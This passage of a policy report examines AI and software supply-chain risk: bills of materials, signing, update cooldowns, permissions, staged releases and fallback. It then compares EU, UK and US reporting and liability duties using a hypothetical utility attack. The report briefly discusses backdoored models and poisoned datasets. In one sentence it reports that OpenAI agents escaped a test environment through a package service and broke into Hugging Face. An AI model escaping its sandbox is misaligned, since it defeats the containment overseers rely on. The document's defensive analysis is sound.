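Leaked credentials stay usable for even longer. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 94 days to deal with secrets researchers had discovered in GitHub repositories, according to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). Dividing responsibility among suppliers can't explain much of this delay, because the owner of a leaked key can normally cancel it without asking anyone. *No One to Blame* (2026) classifies the conditions that prevent accountability for AI, which include diluted responsibility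 among teams within one organisation as well as gaps between organisations. LiteLLM's team could have cancelled its exposed master key without anyone's permission, but the key still worked 136 days later.

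## Technical measures that limit the spread

Because repairs are slow, suppliers and operators also need ways to stop a bad component from spreading widely or to limit the harm it does when it arrives. Most of these measures predate modern AI, and none works against every kind of failure.

| Measure | Malicious library release | Backdoor in a base model | Faulty update | Outage or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
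| Inventory | Speeds up the search afterwards | Helps if it records which model derives from which | Speeds up the search afterwards | Shows which services depend on the supplier |
| Signature or provenance record | Stops a fake, but not a release from the supplier's own pipeline | Stops an altered copy, but not a defect from training | No help | No help |
| Delayed update | Stops it if someone finds it during the wait | Little help | Stops it if the delay covers that kind of update | No help |
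| Narrow permissions, separate networks | Leave less to steal | Limit what the model can do | Little help | No help |
| Staged release | Reaches fewer operators | Little help | Reaches fewer operators | No help |
| Second supplier | Helps if it doesn't use the same library | Helps if staff compare the answers | Helps | Helps |
| Manual fallback | Keeps the service going during repairs | Helps once someone notices | Helps | Helps |

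### Inventories

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, the components inside those, and so on. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the models, datasets and services in an AI system.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published with 17 partner organisations on 29 July 2026, is the latest official guidance on what any SBOM should contain. It sets out 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, the other components it needs, a hash, and the method used to compute the hash. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The other nine fields describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, when, and with which tool.

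For AI, CISA refers readers to voluntary guidance that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. The guidance has 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The elements include a hash of the model file, the earlier model it derives from, the origin of each dataset, and the outside services that the system calls. The working group considered including how much a system can decide on its own, but left it out. That information would help an operator judge how much damage a compromise could do.

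The two competing formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP. Both now have fields for models and training data, and CISA advises organisations to accept either. Sheh and Geappen compare such lists to the ingredients on a food packet. A model card, in which developers describe a model's performance and intended uses, is more like the nutrition label. Sheh and Geappen also describe TAIBOM, a British project that aims to cover everything from training data to a system's results, but in 2025 it covered only single neural networks.

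Suppose a warning names version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM. The water company's security staff search all their bills of materials for the standard identifier, pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.7, which gives the registry, name and version. They find a match inside the maintenance assistant and use the dependency records to identify the product and its vendor. This search takes minutes, whereas writing to every supplier could take weeks. The staff then check for a vendor advisory in a machine-readable format such as VEX, which can state whether the flaw affects the product.

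This search covers only finished products. The scanner Trivy ran in LiteLLM's build pipeline but was not part of LiteLLM, so a list of LiteLLM's components would normally leave it out. A developer may also have installed the malicious version for a test and deleted it an hour later, and staff would need the machine's logs to find that. Online services change so often that, as CISA acknowledges, a new list for every change might overwhelm both supplier and customer.

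### How complete the lists are

CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a flaw in a component doesn't affect them if the component isn't on the list. This conclusion is safe only if the list is complete. CISA thinks data quality has improved enough since 2021 that recipients can expect the data to be accurate. Recent measurements don't support this view for Python, the main language of AI software.

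Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, installed the components of 200 Python projects to see what each project contained, then compared the results with lists from four free tools. The tools found between 32% and 66% of the components, and gave the right version for between 22% and 70% of those they found. If these averages hold for a typical library, even the best tool would list it with the right version less than half the time. Trivy, which can also produce SBOMs, found the smallest share. The best tools found 98% of components in Java projects and 87% in JavaScript projects.

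Many Python projects contribute to the problem by not specifying library versions. In 62% of the cases where GitHub's tool gave no version for a Python library, the project's requirements file named the library without one. A tool that reads only the source code can't determine which version an installer will later choose. A vendor would therefore do better to generate its list of libraries after building the product.

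Different tools also produce different lists. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six tools on 3,287 projects and found that they agreed on only 8% to 13% of packages on average, depending on the language. The main gaps remained a year later. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that disagreement grows when a project has no lockfile, a file recording the exact version of everything installed. Some tools then return an empty list, which someone searching in a hurry could mistake for a clean result. Manually installed software is also easy to miss. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 Docker images in which 51% contained such software, and leading tools missed 30% to 70% of these installations.

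AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) identify models well but describe their origins poorly. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. Every AIBOM included the model's name, version and identifier, so an operator could use them to find where it runs a particular model. But only 39% named a dataset. If someone discovered a poisoned dataset, the AIBOMs for most of the models would not show whether they had been trained on it.

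Only 0.2% of the lists had a description that was more than a placeholder. The tool may have caused some of the gaps, since fields such as intended use were empty for every model. The score also measures only whether a field is filled in, not whether its contents are true.

The tools in these studies are mostly free, so an operator's main expense is staff time to collect, check and update the lists. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*, written for water utilities, recommends AIBOMs to identify the outside services an AI system relies on. Even a partial list can identify some of these services, but it can't show that a component is absent.

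### Signatures and provenance records

To sign a file, a supplier uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file. A provenance record is a signed statement of how the file was produced, such as which pipeline built it and from which code. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing models too, including the copies that developers save during training, and checking each signature before the next stage of training begins.

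These checks help protect against an altered copy of a model or a fake published under a trusted name. They might also have stopped the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, which the attackers uploaded themselves, but only if LiteLLM had already been publishing provenance records and users' tools had rejected any release without one.

The October release was unsafe even though it came from LiteLLM's genuine pipeline. Jensen and Wang report that the attacker had redirected the release process to a malicious code repository. A record naming this repository might have alerted a careful user, but the attacker also controlled the usual repository and could have put the malicious code there instead.

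A model's signature can show a hospital that nobody has changed the weights since the safety tests, but not that the training data was clean. Similarly, CISA says the signature on a software bill of materials (SBOM) confirms who made the list and that nobody has changed it, but not that the list is accurate or complete. A hospital that uses a hosted model can't check the model's signature itself because it doesn't have the model file.

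Signing a file takes a computer almost no time. Most of the effort goes into protecting the secret keys and replacing stolen ones.

Signatures are themselves a shared component, because most suppliers rely on the same few cryptographic algorithms. Anyone who broke one could forge the signatures of every supplier that uses it. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, so it does not show whether software signatures are at risk. The companies say they see no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

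A supplier can re-sign its current software with a new algorithm fairly quickly. Old equipment is harder to update, because a pump controller that can verify only one kind of signature may need new firmware or even replacement.

### Fixed versions and delayed updates

Pinning a library to one version keeps out malicious new releases, but also bug fixes, until someone updates the pin. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning the hash as well as the version. A pipeline that identified the Trivy add-on by its hash would have kept using the original code when the attackers moved the version labels.

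Delayed updates, which programmers call cooldowns, are a compromise. The update tool ignores each new release until it has been public for a set number of days, in the hope that someone finds any malware first.

Suppose 50 operators each update once a day at random times, and a malicious release is available for two hours. On average, 2/24 of them (about 8%, or four operators) will install it. If all of them wait seven days before installing any new release, none will install the malicious one, as long as someone catches it within that week. The wait also delays urgent repairs by seven days.

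| Policy | Malicious release available for two hours | Urgent repair |
|---|---|---|
| Update daily | Reaches about 8% of operators | Arrives within a day |
| Wait seven days | Reaches none if someone catches it in time | Arrives seven days later |
| Wait seven days, except for announced security repairs | Reaches none if someone catches it in time | Arrives within a day if there is an advisory |
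| Fixed version, updated by hand | Reaches only those who happen to update in those two hours | Arrives when staff install it |

The choice between the first two policies depends on how fast attackers exploit known flaws. If h is the daily chance that they break in through an unrepaired flaw, the chance over seven days is 1 − (1 − h)⁷. This equals 8% when h is about 1.2%. If malicious releases and urgent flaws are equally common and equally harmful, waiting is safer only when h is below about 1.2%.

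In 2026, LiteLLM's users faced risks from updating too soon and from updating too late. Someone who updated daily at a random time had about a 17% chance of installing at least one of the year's two malicious releases. In April, attackers also exploited an ordinary flaw in LiteLLM within days of its disclosure, when a strict seven-day wait before installing updates would still have blocked the fix.

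An exception for security fixes avoids most of this conflict. William Woodruff, a leading advocate of cooldowns, pointed out in an online discussion that GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, skips the wait when there is a security advisory. The exception doesn't help if the maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it.

In eight of the ten supply-chain attacks Woodruff examined, the attackers had less than a week to reach victims, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). A seven-day wait might therefore have failed in the other two. It would also have failed against the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, because the malicious version had been public for about five weeks when an engineer noticed the backdoor in March 2024. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* adds that waiting does nothing about accidental flaws, which may remain in published versions for years.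 A backdoor in a model could also go unnoticed for much longer than a week.

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait to install new releases rely on others to install the malware and be harmed by it. A commenter in a forum thread about the essay replied that security scanners, not victims, had detected the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks. But a victim, Callum McMahon, found the malware in the March LiteLLM attack after it crashed his machine. If everyone waited a week, detection would depend much more on the companies that scan new releases, and nobody knows how many attacks they would miss.

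Few projects chose to delay updates when they had to set up the delay themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot. In the ten months after GitHub introduced the cooldown option in July 2025, 135 of them (9%) adopted it, most commonly with a seven-day delay. Of 75 adoptions made only for security, 43 followed a warning from an automatic checking tool, which suggests that prompts and default settings matter more than general awareness.

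Dependabot now waits by default until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, according to a GitHub announcement that Willison (2026) quoted in July 2026. That delay would have been long enough to avoid both malicious LiteLLM releases. However, Dependabot only proposes changes to the versions a project has specified, so it would not have protected LiteLLM's own pipeline, which installed the newest Trivy on every run. That pipeline needed to specify an exact version of Trivy or use an installer that delays new releases.

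### Narrow permissions and separated networks

Narrow permissions limit the damage from a bad component even if nobody recognises it, whereas inventories, signatures and delays all depend on someone doing so. For example, a narrower token for LiteLLM's coding agents would have kept the October attacker from taking over every repository.

Credentials that expire quickly help too. If LiteLLM's publishing credentials had expired after a few minutes, the March attackers would have had to use them almost at once.

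An operator can also restrict which outside addresses a machine may contact. Limiting a build machine to a short list of exact addresses would have stopped the March malware from sending out stolen credentials, even though the attackers' address resembled one of LiteLLM's own. In the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested, the model downloads a program from the attacker's website. The same restriction would block that download even if the operator did not know the backdoor existed.

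The permitted connections remain a weakness. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped their test environment through the service that supplied them with software packages. An address list also can't stop a model from giving bad advice that a person then acts on.

The main drawbacks of restricting each program's permissions are extra work and delay. Staff have to decide what each program needs, update its permissions when those needs change, and deal with failures when they set the permissions wrong. This creates pressure to relax the rules, as LiteLLM did with its release approvals just before the October attack.

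After that attack, the company decided to cancel all its credentials for internal systems and outside suppliers, even those it had no evidence the attacker had reached. It also temporarily removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation. With narrower permissions, the company would have had far fewer credentials to replace.

### Staged release

A supplier can send an update to a small group of computers first, check for trouble, and then send it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty rules to 1% of the affected computers and stopped when those computers crashed, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since begun releasing these rules in stages.

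Releasing updates in stages works well for obvious failures such as crashes, but much less well for rare or quiet ones. Suppose a new version of a hosted model makes a dangerous error on average once in 10,000 requests, and the supplier first tries it on 10,000 requests. There is a 37% chance that the error doesn't appear, and if it does, someone still has to recognise it. LiteLLM's fault of July 2026, which only raised customers' bills, might have gone unnoticed through several short stages. A backdoor would go unnoticed at every stage if nobody used its trigger.

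*Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, by the forum user quad, proposes the same approach for software libraries. If a registry had offered each release to a random 5% of users on the first day, the March LiteLLM malware might have been downloaded about 6,000 times instead of 119,000. Phased rollouts would also spread the risk of going first across all users, whereas with cooldowns it always falls on those who haven't set a delay. But registries would have to build this feature, because they normally offer a new release to everybody at once.

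Staged release delays repairs as well as faults, so a supplier needs a faster route for urgent repairs. The supplier also has to decide which customers get each update first. A hospital would reasonably ask to be in a late group for ordinary updates and an early one for security repairs.

### One supplier or several

In 2003, Geer and six other security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had turned the world's computers into a monoculture that a single attack could bring down. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

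Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, disputed the comparison with farming because computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and defences. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, accepted much of this criticism in 2010. He noted that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. A company that runs two systems needs experts in both, and the second system gives attackers another way in. Schneier thought one system run by experts could be safer than two run by less expert staff.

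The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of harm. Suppose two AI suppliers each have an independent 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. If either model can do the hospital's work, the hospital loses the service only when both fail, and the chance of that happening in the same year is 0.04%. But if the hospital sends patient notes to both suppliers, a breach at either one exposes them, and the chance of that is almost 4%. A second supplier therefore makes the service more reliable but the data less secure. The hospital could keep the second model on standby and send it real notes only when needed, but it would then know less about how well that model performs.

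A country benefits from having several suppliers even if each operator uses only one. Suppose response teams can restore five of the same 50 operators each week. If all 50 use one supplier, its failure leads to 275 lost operator-weeks of service. If five suppliers have ten operators each, a failure somewhere is about five times as likely, but each failure leads to only 15 lost operator-weeks. If the suppliers are equally reliable, the expected loss is 73% lower with five than with one. A single supplier would have a lower expected loss only if its chance of failure was less than about 27% of each smaller supplier's.

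A large supplier may be more secure than a small one, since it can afford a security team that the small one can't. But a supplier to all 50 operators is also a more valuable target, which may offset some of that advantage. Nobody has measured these effects in AI suppliers well enough to say which is larger.

The calculation also assumes that the five suppliers fail independently. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and different products may run on the same cloud or contain the same library. A buyer who adds a second supplier without checking for these shared parts may pay more and give attackers another point of entry while gaining little protection.

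Geer and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for services that must stay available, where the alternatives really are separate and each operator can manage its own system well. The critics have the better case when secrecy matters most, when a small operator lacks the staff to look after two systems, or when the choice is between one well-defended supplier and several weak ones.

### Manual fallback

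An operator that can do the work by hand doesn't depend on any software supplier. In March 2019, criminals encrypted computers across the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro. The company kept many of its plants running with manual controls and paper orders, and some retired workers came back to help. Production in one large division still fell to about half at first, and the attack cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

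Manual work is usually slower, so the disruption can last well beyond the failure. Suppose the water company's engineers can deal with 60 alarms an hour with the assistant and 40 without it, and 50 arrive each hour. A 12-hour outage leaves 120 alarms waiting. When the assistant returns, the backlog shrinks by only ten alarms an hour, so clearing it takes another 12 hours. The company would need a way to decide, without the assistant, which alarms can wait.

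Fallback also costs money in years when nothing fails. The operator has to keep enough trained people, print the instructions or store them where the failure can't reach them, and practise. An emergency ward could rank patients without its triage program for one shift a month. This would show how many extra nurses the ward needs when the program is unavailable, and differences between the nurses' rankings and the program's could reveal an unnoticed fault.

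## What the law requires of each party

The law requires some of these precautions, but only from certain companies in the chain. The duties differ by country, and several already enacted do not apply yet.

To compare the parties' legal duties, suppose twenty utilities, ten for electricity and ten for water, use the same AI maintenance assistant. A vendor builds it on machines rented from a cloud company and sells it as a program that runs on the utilities' own machines. An integrator connects it to their work-order systems, and the program sends questions to an AI developer's hosted model. An attacker plants credential-stealing code in a free library that volunteers maintain, and the vendor's next release carries the code to all twenty utilities. Nineteen lose passwords but keep running. At the twentieth, a water company, the attacker uses the stolen passwords to disable the company's computers,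 and 30,000 homes have no water for a day.

### The EU's duties to report and repair

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its main duties fall on the manufacturer, in this case the vendor. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting and any severe incident that affects a product's security. Malicious code that reaches customers through the product counts as a severe incident.

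The vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month after that. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The vendor must also tell affected users about the incident and, where necessary, what they can do to protect themselves.

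The duty to repair starts later, on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must fix flaws without delay, supply free security updates (normally for at least five years) and keep a bill of materials that covers at least the components they use directly. If the flaw is in someone else's component, they must also tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written. Before that date, the Act requires the vendor to report the malicious library but not to remove it. The Act's fines also start in December 2027, so the reporting duty has little force for its first 15 months.

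The volunteers have no duties under the Act, because it exempts free software supplied without a commercial purpose. A package registry doesn't become a manufacturer just by hosting the library. Foundations and similar bodies that support free software intended for commercial use count as open-source software stewards, a separate category. From December 2027, a steward must have a security policy and report exploited flaws in software it helps to develop, but authorities can't fine it. A company that gives away a library and sells an enterprise version, as LiteLLM's does, would probably count as a manufacturer. The maintainers' duties therefore depend on how they earn money, and hardly at all on how many critical services use their code.

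The utilities come under NIS2, a 2022 directive on the security of essential services that each EU country must turn into national law. The deadline was October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 countries that they had not finished, so the exact duties and starting dates vary by country. NIS2 mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations, including cloud companies and managed service providers, which run IT systems for other businesses.

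NIS2 has the same three reporting stages, at 24 hours, 72 hours and a month. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, so the nineteen utilities that lost only passwords might have to report as well. If they all did, the authorities would receive 60 reports from the utilities and three from the vendor, all about one library.

NIS2 also requires utilities to manage the risks from their direct suppliers, which here are the vendor and the integrator. The utilities don't have to examine the library or the model, which are one step further up the supply chain. The integrator would have to report only if it counts as a managed service provider and the incident significantly affected its own service. The cloud company would also have to report only if the incident significantly affected its own service.

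### The AI Act and its postponed rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for base models, which it calls general-purpose AI models, and another for high-risk AI systems.

The rules for models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Developers must tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do, and describe the type and origin of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, protect them from attackers and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission gained the power to fine model developers on 2 August 2026.

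The model worked properly in the twenty-utilities case, so its developer has nothing to report. Even if a fault in the model had cut off the water, the developer might not have had to report it. For critical infrastructure, the Act defines a serious incident as a "serious and irreversible disruption", and a day without water is reversible. The duty to report would be clearer if someone had died or suffered serious harm to their health.

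An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. The Act gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, test its accuracy and security, and make human oversight possible. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and report problems to the provider.

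These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

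The postponement includes Article 25, which would require companies to pass information along the chain. The maintenance assistant probably isn't a safety component, because it only suggests repairs. But if the integrator adapted it to monitor water pressure and raise alarms, the integrator would become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on that role's duties. The vendor would have to give the integrator the necessary information, technical access and help. However, Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes an exception for an original provider that expressly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A vendor could therefore avoid the duty by including one sentence to that effect in its terms of use.

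Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. Free open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The integrator could therefore insist on such an agreement with the AI developer, but not with the volunteers whose library caused the problem.

### Compensation under the EU's new product liability rules

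The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The previous directive, from 1985, did not make clear whether it covered software. The new one expressly does, whether the software runs on the customer's machine or as an online service.

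The vendor could not escape liability by blaming the free library, because a manufacturer is responsible for the components it builds into its product. Blaming the criminal who exploited the defect would not help either. If the technical evidence is too complex for the victim to prove the case fully, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm. The volunteers are exempt, as they are under the Cyber Resilience Act.

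Only individuals can claim, however, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the loss of data they don't use for work. Someone who became seriously ill because a home dialysis machine had no water might have a claim against the vendor, but a neighbour who only had to buy bottled water would not, and neither would any of the twenty utilities. The old rules still apply to an assistant that the vendor put on the market before 9 December.

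### The UK's current rules and the bill to replace them

British utilities are subject to the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018. According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, twelve regulators enforce them, and organisations have to report an incident only if it significantly disrupts their service. They have 72 hours to do so. If all twenty utilities were British, only the water company that lost its supply would have to report under these rules. Its regulator might well treat the incident as an ordinary attack on one company, because nobody would have had to tell it about the other nineteen.

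Data-protection law might fill part of this gap. An organisation that loses personal data must tell the privacy regulator within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. But that regulator would look at harm to the people whose data was lost, and might not ask which other utilities run the same program.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations to report incidents that could have a significant impact, even if services are still running. They would have 24 hours to send a first notification and 72 hours to send a fuller report. The bill was introduced in November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). It was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take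 up the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Managed service providers, some digital services and data centres would also have to warn customers who were likely to have been harmed. Business Quarter reports that this duty would begin after the provider had submitted its full report, so a customer might wait three days or more. A good supplier would warn customers sooner, but the bill would not require this.

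The bill would also let regulators designate critical suppliers and place security duties on them. The UK government's *Designating critical suppliers* sets out the conditions. The supplier must rely on network and information systems and must supply a regulated organisation directly. An incident at the supplier must be capable of disrupting essential services in a way likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. The regulator must also consider whether customers could realistically get the product elsewhere and whether other rules already deal with the risk.

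The vendor in the example could meet these conditions even though no single utility is very important, because a regulator may count the combined effect on all of a supplier's customers. The vendor serves both electricity and water companies, and each sector's regulator would make its own decision after consulting the other. In the government's example of a supplier shared by the two sectors, both regulators designate the supplier and coordinate the timing.

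A regulator would find it harder to designate the AI developer, because the developer sells to the vendor and not to a utility. The regulator could do so if the integrator were a regulated managed service provider that bought the model directly from the developer. Even then, the developer could argue that other models are available. The time needed to switch models would weaken that argument in practice, since the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude.

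Designation would not begin as soon as the bill became law. The clause doesn't specify any security duties, as a committee debate in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12* shows. Ministers have to set those in later regulations, after a consultation, and the new reporting rules also depend on later regulations.

In August, during the bill's passage, the government proposed an addition that would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier's products, or to remove them, on national security grounds. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that the public notice would not have to name the supplier. If the supplier made an AI model, such an order could leave many utilities looking for a replacement at the same time. In October, the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents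 happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. This amendment would also need later regulations.

### Direct oversight of suppliers to finance

Financial regulators in the EU and the UK can already supervise some shared suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology service contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU's three financial supervisors used these registers to identify suppliers on which many firms depend. In November 2025, they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including cloud companies, data centre operators and network providers, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

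Supervisors can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties. The list includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that AI developers were likely to qualify in future but gave no timetable. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) adds that some AI companies have expressed interest in joining the regime.

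The British equivalent began operating on 13 July 2026, when the Treasury's first four designations took effect. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists them as the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These businesses must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. They must also follow six fundamental rules, similar to those for financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*.

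These designations cover the companies that dominate the cloud market. They don't cover OpenAI directly, although most of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey used its models. Firms that use those models through Microsoft's cloud may benefit from oversight of Microsoft, but it is unclear how much a regulator would learn about the models that way.

British oversight also covers only services to the financial sector, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. If a bank and a water company use the same data centre, the regime covers only the services to the bank, and any improvement for the water company would be a side effect. In both the EU and the UK, financial firms remain responsible for managing their suppliers, so a bank can't blame the regulator for missing a problem.

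### Sector rules and voluntary commitments in the US

The United States has no general law like NIS2, and a utility's duties depend mostly on what it supplies. Electricity companies that run the main grid must follow standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. If an attack compromises certain systems that control the grid, they must report it within one hour of establishing that it is reportable. They must report a failed attempt by the end of the next day. The ten electricity companies in the example might have nothing to report under these standards, because a maintenance assistant normally runs on the office network.

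The standards also require grid companies to plan for supply-chain risks when they buy important control systems, for instance by asking vendors to disclose security incidents. But the standards do not bind vendors, and they expressly do not cover whether a vendor keeps its promises.

Water companies have fewer federal duties. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and update the assessment every five years. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Several states sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October.

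Congress passed a broader reporting law in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. It requires reports to CISA within 72 hours of a substantial incident and within 24 hours of a ransom payment, but these duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA postponed the rule from October 2025 to May 2026. Without that rule, the water company that lost its supply might not have to report to any federal cybersecurity agency, though some states have their own requirements.

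The federal government can also influence suppliers as a customer. In 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began requiring federal agencies to collect signed statements from software suppliers that they had followed secure development practices. In January 2026, OMB dropped this as a general requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for, including whether to request a bill of materials. Agencies can now concentrate on their riskiest software, but a supplier may get different requests from different agencies, or none at all.

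Other OMB rules, issued in April 2025 specifically for AI, require agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI, which includes AI in safety-critical parts of dams and electrical grids. Agencies must also protect themselves against dependence on one vendor when they buy AI. These rules apply to a dam that a federal agency runs but not to a private power company.

Private operators get advice rather than legal requirements. In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divides responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud companies, AI developers, operators, civil society and government. It comes closer than any American statute to assigning tasks to all of these parties.

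State laws on advanced AI mostly address much larger disasters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The theft of passwords through a vendor's library would not qualify as a critical safety incident. A similar New York law, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. A 2025 Montana law deals more directly with operators, requiring a risk management policy for AI systems that control critical infrastructure.

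Some of the largest companies have also made voluntary commitments to the federal government, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The accord could improve the security of widely used base models, but it contains no commitments for the vendor, the integrator or the volunteers.

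### Who has paid for the CrowdStrike failure

The twenty utilities would probably have to rely on their contracts with the vendor to recover their losses. The lawsuits over the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 are the best available test of how such recovery works when one supplier harms many customers.

Delta Air Lines' suit against CrowdStrike in Georgia has to overcome a liability cap and a rule that generally bars customers from suing for negligence over a broken contract. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta proceed with its gross negligence claim, which can defeat a cap under Georgia law. She noted Delta's argument that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. She also let Delta pursue a computer trespass claim, based on its allegation that CrowdStrike changed Delta's systems without permission. The ruling only allows Delta to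 try to prove these claims.

Passengers have had more success suing Delta than suing its supplier, CrowdStrike. In 2025, a federal judge in Georgia let some of them pursue Delta over refunds, while a judge in Texas dismissed a passenger suit against CrowdStrike, ruling that federal airline law barred the claims. Airline law wouldn't bar claims by the 30,000 households without water, but they would have no contract with the vendor, and American courts seldom award compensation for purely financial losses without one. A judge dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's shareholders in January 2026.

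The US Department of Transportation also investigated how Delta, the operator, had treated its passengers, and closed the investigation in 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' cyber insurer refused to pay the airline's claim, telling a federal court in Illinois that third parties had already compensated United in full. If so, at least one large CrowdStrike customer has recovered its losses, but without a public ruling that smaller customers could use.

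A utility suing the vendor would have to argue gross negligence, as Delta does. It might point out that the vendor's pipeline installed the newest version of every library without checking it. Courts have not settled whether this practice is grossly negligent, and that is harder to argue because many companies do the same.

### The twenty utilities compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026, leaving aside contracts and the separate duty to report losses of personal data.

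| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers and package registry | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Vendor | Reports to ENISA and a national response team at 24 hours, 72 hours and a month; warns its users | No duty to report; a regulator could designate it once the bill and later regulations are in force | No general federal duty to report |
| Integrator | Same three stages, to national authorities, if it is a managed service provider and its own service suffers | No duty until the bill's rules start | No general federal duty |
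| AI developer and cloud company | Nothing to report, because the attack did not affect their services | Same | Same |
| Nineteen utilities that lost passwords | Probably report to national authorities at 24 hours, 72 hours and a month | No report | Electricity: within an hour if the attack compromised grid controls. Water: usually none |
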